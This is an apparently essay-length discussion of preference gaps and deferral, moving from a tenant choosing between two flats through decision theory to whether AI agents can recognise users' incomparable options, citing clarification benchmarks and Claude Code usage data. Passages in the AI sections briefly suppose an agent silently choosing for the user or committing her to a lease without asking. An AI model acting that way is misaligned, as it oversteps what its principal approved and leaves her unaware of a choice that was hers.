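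Psychologists who call this kind of deferral a mistake usually compare it with value maximisation, and she could reply that she has no complete ranking to maximise. A simpler objection uses only the preferences she does have. She prefers either flat to the sofa, and her only gap is between the two flats. By deferring, she stays on the sofa, which is the only one of the three options that she ranks below another.

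### Taking nothing as an option

Gerasimou works out what happens if taking nothing counts as an option, d, on every menu. Assume that x ≻ d for every other option x, and let C\* describe what the agent does when d is included. If she has a gap between x and y and follows maximally dominant choice among the real options, then

- C\*({x, d}) = {x};
- C\*({x, y, d}) = {d}.

When she defers from the longer menu, she chooses d and rejects x. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), she should then never choose x from a menu that includes d, but she does so from the shorter menu. The same violation occurs whenever she defers from a menu of two or more options.

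An agent who defers because of overload violates WARP in the same way. An agent who defers because nothing is good enough doesn't violate it, since d is then at least as good as every other option on the menu.

Gerasimou replies by applying WARP only when the agent takes something. Treating deferral as an ordinary option would group his model with the many models of inconsistent behaviour and hide the fact that the agent's choices between real options are fully consistent. Keeping deferral separate also lets researchers measure how closely people's decisions fit his rule, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues did for choices among headphones. Gerasimou concedes that whether the agent's behaviour as a whole is rational is "to some extent a philosophical problem".

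The reply shows that the tenant has stable preferences between flats, which an observer can learn from what she takes, but it does not show that she was right to take nothing. The objection was about that decision, and Gerasimou exempts it from the test instead of showing that it passes.

His own defence of WARP also makes the exemption harder to accept. He argues that choosing A over B is stronger evidence of a preference when the person could have deferred. This treats deferring as an alternative she rejected, so it is odd not to count it as an alternative when she chooses it.

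She has no reason to take flat A rather than flat B, and a defender of deferral might say she needs one before taking A. But she also has no reason to choose the sofa over either flat, and she has a good reason not to. If having no reason to choose a flat over one alternative rules that flat out, the sofa should be ruled out too, because she has no reason to choose it over either of its alternatives.

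The exemption makes more sense for groups than for a tenant who decides alone and knows that the flats will be gone by Friday, since that tenant controls the result. A jury that cannot agree on a verdict has not chosen a retrial over both verdicts, even if every juror would have preferred either verdict to a retrial, because the retrial results from a procedure that no juror controls.

A tenant who picks any undominated flat also violates WARP, but she never ends up with a flat when she prefers another on the menu. If she defers, she ends up with no flat, which she ranks below every other outcome.

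### The money pump

Gerasimou also defends his rule by arguing that it prevents money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave a person worse off, like the tenant's swaps from A+ to B and then to A.

One round costs her £20 a month. The trader can then offer her B again, followed by A at £1,220. He can preserve the preference gap between A and B by raising both rents in turn, so the swaps could continue until she preferred the sofa.

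The pump works only if she keeps accepting, and under a preference gap accepting is permitted but not required. If she tossed a coin at each offer, she would complete any given pair of swaps one time in four. The pump is therefore an argument only against picking that ignores earlier offers.

Someone who already has a flat can block the money pump at its first step by refusing to swap her flat for another when there is a preference gap between them, but this doesn't support deferring when she has no flat.

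| What she has | What she can take | If she takes nothing | Does she prefer anything on offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | B | she keeps A+ | no |
| the sofa | A+ or B | she keeps the sofa | yes, both flats |

She can have the protection without ending up on the sofa. When she has no flat, she takes any undominated one. After that, she moves only to a flat she prefers to her current one, as under Bewley's inertia rule. If she prefers several, she takes one that is undominated among them.

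A tenant who does this never ends up with a flat worse than one she passed up. Suppose she ends up with flat h after passing up a better flat r. Let k be the flat she had immediately after passing up r. All her later moves were improvements, so h ≽ k. Since r ≻ h, transitivity implies r ≻ k. But then she would not have passed up r for k.

Someone who defers permanently fails this test at the first menu, because she ends up with something worse than either A or B. She also loses more than the victim of a single round of the pump, who still has a flat but overpays by £20 a month.

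### Stopping a choice by adding an option

The tenant who defers is also vulnerable to anyone who can add an option to her menu. Suppose she is staying in a hostel and is about to rent flat A. The hostel's owner, who would like another month's income, shows her an advertisement for flat B. She then rents neither flat and stays in the hostel. He spends nothing to bring this about, and B only has to be incomparable with A.

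The rule that protects the tenant from the money pump gives other people a different way to take her money. If she knows that seeing the advertisement for flat B will make her defer and end up in the hostel, she would pay £50 not to be shown it, because she prefers flat A with £50 less in the bank to the hostel. A tenant who was willing to pick would have no reason to pay, because she would end up with A or B, and neither is worse for her than A.

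*Buridanic Competition* (Bachi and Spiegler, 2014) studies consumers who behave like this in a market. The title refers to Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot decide between two piles of hay. Each product is scored on two qualities, and having no product counts as (0, 0). A consumer offered (2, 2) and (1, 1) takes (2, 2). If (1, 3) replaces (1, 1), neither product is better on both qualities, and the consumer buys neither and gets (0, 0).

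Two firms compete for these consumers, and each decides how good to make its product on each quality. In the simplest version, a sale brings in 1 and costs the firm the average of the two qualities, so a firm that offers an average quality of 1 makes no profit. Consumers take a product if it is at least as good as the other on both qualities and better on one. Otherwise they stick with their default. Under an "opt-in" rule, the default is to have no product. Under an "opt-out" rule, each consumer starts assigned to one of the firms.

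The table compares the results with those for ordinary consumers, who can weigh the two qualities against each other.

| Consumers | Average quality offered | What consumers do | Average quality they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | buy | 1 |
| Avoid trade-offs, all opt-in | 1 | buy nothing | 0 |
| Avoid trade-offs, nearly all opt-in | close to 1 | at most about a third buy | at most about ⅓ |
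| Avoid trade-offs, all opt-out | ½ | stay with the firm they started with | ½ |

Under the opt-in rule, a firm gains nothing by making its product hard to compare, because the consumer then buys from neither firm. The firms therefore compete until they make no profit. They end up with excellent products, but nobody buys either because neither is better than the other in both respects. Under the opt-out rule, each firm keeps its own customers whenever the comparison is hard. Both firms therefore make their products hard to compare, which lets them offer less.

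*Buridanic competition* (2018), the published version of the paper, describes such apparent biases as tending to "protect" consumers by drawing better offers from firms. A reputation for walking away could be a reason to defer, but it helps only people who sometimes buy. When all consumers in the model start with nothing and refuse to make trade-offs, they attract the best offers but don't benefit from them.

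These consumers never trade one quality against the other, even when one product is far better on the first and barely worse on the second. Bachi and Spiegler call this an extreme case. People with narrower preference gaps would buy more often, and it would be harder to make them defer.

Firms that earn money only from sales also have no motive to stall consumers. In a related model by Gerasimou and Papi (2017), firms must weigh the wider appeal of a long menu against the risk of overloading consumers and losing them. The worry is about people who benefit when nothing is chosen, such as the hostel's owner, or a politician who wants to keep the present law and proposes a rival reform to divide the supporters of change.

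### Regret, self-blame and relief

Taking nothing might have benefits that a ranking of flats leaves out. Mary Frances Luce's 1998 paper *Choosing to avoid* is about decisions that set highly valued goals against each other, such as how much safety to give up in a car for other benefits. In two experiments, people reported less negative emotion when they could avoid the decision, for example by keeping the status quo. They avoided more often when the decision was more distressing. In the first experiment, those who avoided also felt less negative about the decision afterwards. In the second, longer response times went with more avoidance, which is evidence that people were not just trying to save effort.

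Gerasimou cites this work to explain why someone might defer even though she knows that every option is better than none. She expects to regret a bad choice and blame herself for it. If avoiding those feelings matters more to the tenant than getting a flat, deferring is not a mistake. But the feelings can make deferral rational only by making her prefer it, all things considered, and then the puzzle disappears because she no longer ranks deferral below every option. This explanation doesn't need a preference gap.

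Relief from regret can also justify deferring only if deferring does reduce regret. *Decision avoidance and post decision regret*, a meta-analysis of 59 effects from 13 papers, covers five ways of avoiding a decision, including deferring, delegating and keeping the status quo. On average, avoidance lowered regret by slightly less than a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Only keeping the status quo lowered it reliably. A tenant who turns down a swap and keeps her flat may therefore be right to expect less regret. There is less evidence that a tenant who turns down two flats and continues to sleep on a sofa will feel better, although 13 papers on five kinds of avoidance are too few to settle the question.

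Not all unpleasant feelings lead people to defer. *Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016) found that fear unrelated to the decision made consumers more likely to choose something.

Sometimes deferring spares the decision-maker a hard choice but leaves someone else worse off. Bachi and Spiegler give the example of an official who must hire a builder and may have to justify his decision to his superiors. If one builder is cheaper and another is faster, staying with a default provider may be easier to defend than choosing between them. Deferring may then be sensible for the official even if his employer would be better off with either of the new builders.

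### Deferring for now and deferring for good

The objection to taking nothing is strongest when the decision is final. A tenant who waits until Friday while both flats remain available can still take either one. If she might learn something useful in the meantime, waiting can be worth the discomfort.

But she may lose both flats while she waits. Suppose either flat is worth £5,000 a year more to her than the sofa. As before, choosing the wrong flat costs her £900 on average, a fortnight's wait costs her £200, and she has an even chance of learning which flat is better. If r is the chance that both flats go while she waits, waiting rather than signing now is worth

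(1 − r) × ½ × £900 − r × £5,000 − £200.

This is positive only if r is below about 4.6%.

Waiting can also do harm if people discard options while they hesitate. In *The Effects of Social Pressure on Fundamental Choices*, Giarlotta, Khan and colleagues (2026) model someone who has to make a once-in-a-lifetime decision, such as how much education to get. She cares about her own tastes and about staying close to what the people around her choose.

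She decides in two stages. In the first, she cannot weigh these two aims against each other, so she puts off the decision and discards only the levels of education that do worse on one aim and no better on the other. Under fairly standard assumptions, she keeps every level between her own ideal and the group's average. In the second stage, she can weigh the aims, and she adds a third aim of staying close to what she expects the group to choose in future. She then chooses the best of the remaining levels.

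She cannot recover the levels she discarded, just as a job offer lapses if nobody accepts it in time. If she expects the group to move far beyond both its present average and her own ideal, she may have given up the level that would now be best for her.

Giarlotta and colleagues then let people affect one another. In their numerical example, two people both have an ideal level of 1, and each expects the other to move to a much higher level later. Without deferral, the only equilibrium is for one person to choose 3.75 and the other 4, where neither would change their choice given the other's. If they first narrow their options, they always end up at the same level as each other, which can be anything from 1 to 3.75.

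The worst case is level 1. Each person's ideal then matches the other's choice, so each has kept only that level and neither can move up. Their combined payoff is 32.125 lower than without deferral. The person who cares more about the future loses 29 of this.

But deferral does not always hurt them. If both settle at 3.75, the same payoffs give them a combined total 0.875 higher than without deferral, because one of them is no longer penalized for differing from the other. The harm in this model comes from permanently narrowing the options before everything that matters is known. Everyone still ends up with something, and someone who could wait without discarding any options would avoid the loss.

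Waiting can also turn into final deferral without anyone intending it. In *The Consequences of Doing Nothing* (Tykocinski and Pittman, 1998), people who had missed an attractive opportunity tended to turn down a later one that was much less attractive but still worth having. A tenant who hesitated over flat A at £1,200 might refuse it at £1,300 because it would remind her of what she missed, even if she still preferred the flat to the sofa. Another experiment in the paper weakened the effect by giving avoidance greater drawbacks.

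O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, describe a different cause of deferral. In their model, a person may pass up an attractive task because she plans to do a better one, which she then never completes. The tenant might turn down both flats because she intends to search the whole city, and then keep putting off the search.

She can guard against both by deciding in advance when to stop. For example, she might give herself until Friday, provided both flats are likely to be available until then, and toss a coin if she still has no preference. She could also ask her partner to choose, which avoids the objection to taking nothing because it gets her a flat. If the flats were on a par, Chang would object to the coin toss, but Chang's alternative is to commit to one of them, which also gets the tenant a flat.

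## Can an AI agent recognise a preference gap?

A tenant who cannot choose between two flats usually knows she is stuck, but an AI agent looking for flats on her behalf may not. To consult her about incomparable flats and decide everything else itself, the agent needs a way to detect which flats are incomparable. Without a good detector, it may sign for a flat when it should have asked her, or bother her about pairs she could easily have ranked.

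The AI agent has to detect a gap in the tenant's preferences. An estate agent can notice that a client is torn between two flats without being torn herself, and an AI agent with complete preferences could likewise keep an accurate record of the tenant's gaps. Having gaps of its own doesn't help it detect hers. Thornley's agents have preference gaps between different shutdown times, but they can't infer from these whether the tenant can rank A and B.

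Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify gaps, which he calls the Identification Problem. He mostly asks whether an agent itself can find options incomparable. His argument also applies to the tenant's preferences, because designers often build them into the agent as its objectives.

### Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and entropy

Engineers have two basic ways to build an agent that pursues several objectives. One is to give each objective a weight and add up the results. The tenant's agent might calculate the monthly cost of each flat as

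rent + r × minutes of commuting,

where r is the value of a minute in pounds a month. If r is £10, the agent prefers flat A by £50. Whatever the value of r, each flat gets a single number, which leaves no room for a gap. At £8.75 the two flats cost the same, but £20 off the rent of A breaks the tie, so the agent was indifferent.

The other way, Pareto optimisation, uses no weights. It produces a list, called the Pareto front, of the options that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Flats A and B are both on the front, because A is closer and B is cheaper. But a front can also contain options that are easy to rank. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Similarly, if the only alternative to B were a flat 49 minutes away that costs £1,200, both would be on the front, although hardly anyone would pay an extra £350 a month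 to save one minute.

A front can also contain equally good options. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and both bundles can be on the front because neither has more of both fruits. So the agent cannot tell from two options being on the front whether the person prefers one, is indifferent or has a preference gap.

An agent could still use the front as a crude test for preference gaps. If the tenant cares only about rent and commuting time, and wants less of both, then any two flats she cannot rank will both be on the front when they are the only options. An agent that consulted her whenever both flats in a pair were on the front would never miss a gap, but it would ask about almost everything.

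Wang also considers entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. Entropy is high if the agent gives A and B 50% each, and low if it gives them 10% and 90%. An agent may be split because it has a preference gap, because the options are equal, or because it lacks information, so high entropy alone doesn't establish a gap.

The small improvement test can rule out equality here, but not ignorance. In the assistance game, the tenant had a settled rate, and her agent thought £5 and £12.50 equally likely. The agent therefore gives A a 50% chance of being the better flat for her. It gives A+ the same chance, because £20 off the rent does not change which flat is better at either rate. The agent is still uncertain after the improvement, even though the tenant has no preference gap.

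### What follows if agents miss gaps

According to Wang, the Identification Problem causes three further problems, one of which he calls the blockage problem. Designers often want an agent to respect several values that have no exact exchange rate. Suppose all experts in ethics agreed, with complete certainty, that efficiency and fairness both matter and that many ways of weighting them are acceptable. A designer would still have to enter one set of weights, so the agent would treat as settled some choices that the experts agree are open. Wang exempts pure utilitarianism and theories that put their principles in strict order of priority, since these supposedly leave no hard choices.

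If the weights are acceptable, the agent in effect picks for the tenant, as it did when it settled on £10 a minute. This does limited harm, although she may never learn that she had a choice to make.

The untrustworthiness problem is about how people react to such agents. Wang thinks that if Sartre's student had seen at once what to do, we would suspect something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make important decisions for us. He expects people to feel the same about an agent that never finds a choice hard. This seems the weakest of his three points, because people's distrust depends on how the agent appears. A chatbot that writes a sympathetic paragraph about the student's dilemma might win people's trust even if it couldn't detect a gap.

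The unreliability problem affects any agent that learns from what people choose. If Wang goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, he may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after more thought. His travel records look the same in all three cases, so an agent that studies them cannot tell whether it has learned a preference.

### Whether all current agents fail

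Wang's claim is strongest for agents that rank options by a single score, but it is too strong as a claim about what existing technology can represent. In one example, Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who selected every option that was best on at least one of them. The person selected both options when one had utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and the other had 9.1 and 8.88, but selected only one when it was better on both utilities. From 100 such choices, a standard machine-learning method recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same.

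The program could therefore represent a gap and predict where others would occur. The experimental setup made this much easier, though. The simulated person could select two options, and the researchers fixed the number of utilities at two and assumed that no two options were ever exactly equal. If a real person had selected two options out of indifference, the program would have treated this as a conflict between utilities.

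Wang accepts that his argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. He thinks that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona only plays the part of a decision-maker, and has no interest in saving money or seeing Gaudí's buildings. But he accepts that an advanced model can call a choice hard and explain what favours each option.

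He replies that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incomparable. Studies that borrow their methods from economics assume that the model either has a preference or is indifferent. Studies of dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, but finding such a conflict, like finding a Pareto front, doesn't show whether the model has a preference gap, a clear preference or a tie.

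This supports the conclusion that nobody has yet demonstrated the ability, which is weaker than his claim about optimisers. It also matters little to the tenant whether her agent really weighs rent against commuting. She needs it to flag the right pairs of flats, because if it can send emails and make payments, it can commit her to a lease. Wang grants that a model trained on enough human-labelled examples could in theory predict which options people find incomparable, but he objects that suitable labels would be very hard to collect.

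He also holds that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This is true of ordinary purchase records, but Gerasimou's criterion uses behaviour to separate gaps from indifference, if people can select several options or none and defer only when they have a gap.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's own suggestion builds on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person facing such options to a jury in which each juror holds one of the permissible rankings.

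Wang proposes giving the agent an ensemble, or group, of reward models that score the options using slightly different weights. Each set of weights is a permissible way to balance the objectives. Machine-learning ensembles usually combine their models' predictions by a vote, but Wang would require unanimity. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model gives all the options the same score, the agent is indifferent. If the models disagree, the agent has found a hard choice, and a designer who agrees with Chang can make it defer.

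The tenant's agent needs only two models, one for each of the rates she finds reasonable.

| Menu | Model at £5 a minute | Model at £12.50 a minute | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B by £150 | A by £150 | defers |
| A+, B | B by £130 | A+ by £170 | defers |
| A, A+ | A+ by £20 | A+ by £20 | takes A+ |
| B, D | D by £275 | D by £612.50 | takes D |
| A, identical flat next door | equal | equal | takes either |

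The agent passes the small improvement test. Its models rank A and B differently, and they still do after the landlord takes £20 off the rent of A, although both rank this cheaper version, A+, above A. A large enough change in rent brings the models into agreement. Both rank A above B if A's rent falls below £1,050, and B above A if A's rent rises above £1,350.

The ensemble is closer to Pareto optimisation than Wang's criticism of that method suggests. It still selects options that nothing else beats on every measure, but each measure is a complete way of weighing rent against commuting. This removes the false alarm about the flat 49 minutes away, because both models rank B higher.

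The weights have to match the tenant's range. With rates of £9 and £10, both models would favour A, and the agent would sign for it without asking her. With rates of £2 and £20, it would consult her whenever the rent of A was between £930 and £1,650, although she can rank the flats at more than half of those rents. Wang does not say how to find the right weights. He presents the ensemble as a conceptual possibility, does not test whether it is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

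Models can also disagree because they are badly trained. Suppose the tenant has settled on £10 a minute, but her agent has seen few of her past choices, and its two models estimate £7 and £13. One puts B ahead by £70 and the other puts A ahead by £170. The agent would report a gap that she doesn't have, and would still report it if A's rent fell by £20.

Wang contrasts his ensemble with robust optimisation, which allows for a range of weights because the designer does not know the correct ones. In his ensemble, no single set of weights is correct. An observer who saw only the models' scores could not detect this difference in what the weights mean. More data would help if the tenant has a settled rate, because the estimates should then converge on £10.

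The mistake may do little harm to the current decision, since the agent has a reason to ask her either way. It matters more when the agent uses her answer to rank later flats. Her answer helps the agent estimate her rate if she has a settled one, but if she has a gap, she may have answered by tossing a coin, and the agent would be wrong to infer a rate from that.

### How forced choices disguise a gap

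More data may also make preference gaps harder to recognise if it comes from forced choices. Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use the replies to train a reward model, which then guides the language model. Benavoli and colleagues object that these people usually have no option to say that two answers are incomparable.

They model a person who has two utilities and must choose anyway. She takes a weighted average of the utilities, with weight w on one and 1 − w on the other, but w varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x is better than option y on the two utilities. She chooses x if

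w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂ > 0.

Suppose w has mean t and standard deviation τ. The left-hand side then has mean t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂ and standard deviation τ × |d₁ − d₂|. If w varies little and is roughly normally distributed, the chance that she chooses x is approximately

Φ( (t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. This is Lemma 4 in their paper. It has almost the same form as a common model of a person who has one utility and makes random errors.

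Suppose the tenant's utilities are the two rates, t is one half and τ is 0.1. For A against B, d₁ is −£150 and d₂ is £150. The mean is zero, so she chooses each flat half the time. For A+ against B, the differences are −£130 and £170. The mean is £20 and the standard deviation is £30, so she chooses A+ about 75% of the time. Between A+ and A, she always chooses A+.

An agent that assumes she has a single utility would conclude that she values a minute at £8.75 and often makes mistakes. It would estimate that A+ is better than B by £20, and so count every choice of B over A+ as an error. If it were certain of its estimate, it would sign for A+ without asking, like a robot in the assistance game that is certain of a person's utility and expects her to make mistakes.

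The formula depends on how people resolve the conflict between their utilities, but Benavoli and colleagues say other mechanisms produce the same apparent errors.

The forced choices do preserve some evidence of the gap. On average, A+ is £20 better than both A and B. Someone who made random errors of a constant size would make them equally often in both comparisons, but the tenant never makes one between A+ and A. A careful analyst could notice that her apparent errors occur only where rent and commuting conflict. But someone with a single utility might show the same pattern if she found it easier to compare two versions of the same flat than two different flats.

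### Letting people say that they cannot choose

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable, and training agents that can represent several utilities. Allowing such reports creates a new difficulty, because someone with a single utility may also be unable to choose if she cannot notice small differences in it. They represent this with a threshold σ, so that she reports being unable to choose between x and y whenever their utilities differ by at most σ.

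Suppose the tenant values a minute at £8.75 and cannot notice differences of £50 or less. She then cannot choose between A and B, or between A+ and B, which looks like a preference gap. But she also cannot choose between A+ and A, whereas a tenant with two utilities always can. An agent could therefore tell the two cases apart by also asking about A+ and A.

Wang doubts that people can report incomparability reliably. Researchers who add an "incomparable" button beside an "equal" button assume that people can tell a preference gap from indifference or uncertainty, but Wang thinks telling them apart takes rigorous conceptual work that most people have not done. Researchers could rely on a small group of trained experts instead, but they would not be representative, and Wang thinks their judgements would lack democratic legitimacy.

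However, people can provide the evidence without understanding the concept. The tenant only needs to say which flat she would take, and whether £20 off the rent would change her mind. This takes several questions instead of one, which is a serious burden for a company collecting millions of comparisons but a small one for an agent with a single principal. Once the agent has asked her these questions about A and B, it has already involved her in that decision, so the main benefit would be learning how wide her gaps are, so that it could recognise others without asking.

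### When agents ask their users

Several research groups have recently measured how often language-model agents ask a question instead of carrying on. Nearly all of this work concerns missing information.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) created 285 tasks with incomplete instructions by taking tasks that agents could do and removing details, such as which file to use or what counts as a top customer. A second language model played the user and supplied the missing details if the agent asked for them. On one set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could normally complete, removing two details cut its success rate to 38.7%, counting a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. Letting it ask for missing details raised the rate by 41.9 percentage points.

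Pu and colleagues distinguish a task with missing information from a request that has several valid interpretations, which they associate with finding out what people prefer. They test only tasks with missing information. Their simulated user answers questions about the details they removed and tells the agent to use its best judgement about everything else. An agent that asked about a true preference gap would therefore learn nothing. The question would also lower its efficiency score, which measures how much performance improves per question.

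Agents vary widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let three models question a simulated user at any point across 300 sessions with incomplete office tasks.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
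| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. This is debatable, since every task lacked some information, although agents could complete some of them without it. The questions also came late. In a separate experiment on shorter tasks, the researchers supplied the missing information at set points. When the goal was unclear, explaining it a tenth of the way through raised the success rate from 40% to 78%, but doing so halfway through raised it only to 44%. Asking early presumably matters just as much for preference gaps, since the tenant's opinion of flat B is little use once the agent has paid the deposit on flat A.

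Other tests have a similar design. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents on 48 tasks with complete and incomplete instructions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to preferences by removing words such as "black" or "leather" from half of its shopping requests. But if the agent asks, it receives the original request. The imaginary shopper already wanted black, so the agent is uncertain about a settled preference, as in the assistance game.

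Records of real use are more relevant but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another reason was to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%).

An agent should offer a choice between approaches at a preference gap. But the data do not show whether users had a gap, were indifferent, or had a clear preference that Claude didn't know. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

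### What developers tell agents to do

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. But a request can be unambiguous even when the person making it has a preference gap. "Find me the better of these two flats" is a clear instruction, though the tenant who gives it may be unable to say which flat is better. An agent trained to ask about unclear requests might therefore choose one without asking.

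Product settings separately require agents to ask for permission. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. These rules depend on the type of action, not on whether the user has a preference. They also let the agent choose before it asks, so if the tenant's agent requests permission to sign for flat A, she may approve without hearing about flat B.

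Many users waive these checks. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which would not help them notice when the agent had silently chosen between two good options.

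### Tests with conflicting values

A few studies give language models all the relevant facts and a choice between conflicting values, which is much closer to a preference gap. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), models had to give a kidney to one of two patients or flip a coin. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models flipped a coin far less often than human participants did, even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did so the most. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

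Dickerson and colleagues then tried to train four smaller models to recognise when people are undecided, using 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before training, these models never expressed indecision. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers were for cases in which the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin.

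This lends some support to Wang's doubt that models can learn to label hard choices. But the training data pooled everyone's decisions without identifying who made each one, and people disagree about which cases are hard, so no model could have matched them all. An agent with a lot of information about the tenant might do better, although Dickerson and colleagues also report that models shown a few of a person's earlier decisions did not recover that person's preferences.

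*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found the opposite tendency in another set of medical choices. Models took the third option in 79.3% of trials when it was worded "decide randomly", and in 59.1% when it was worded "decline to choose". Whether two patients' claims are comparable cannot depend on how the third option is worded, so at least some of these answers reflect the wording. A high rate is also evidence that a model detects preference gaps only if the model chooses a patient when one has a clearly better claim.

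Both studies treat flipping a coin as a sign of indecision, but an indifferent person would be just as willing to flip one. To identify a gap, researchers would also have to apply the small improvement test, for example by slightly improving one patient's prospects.
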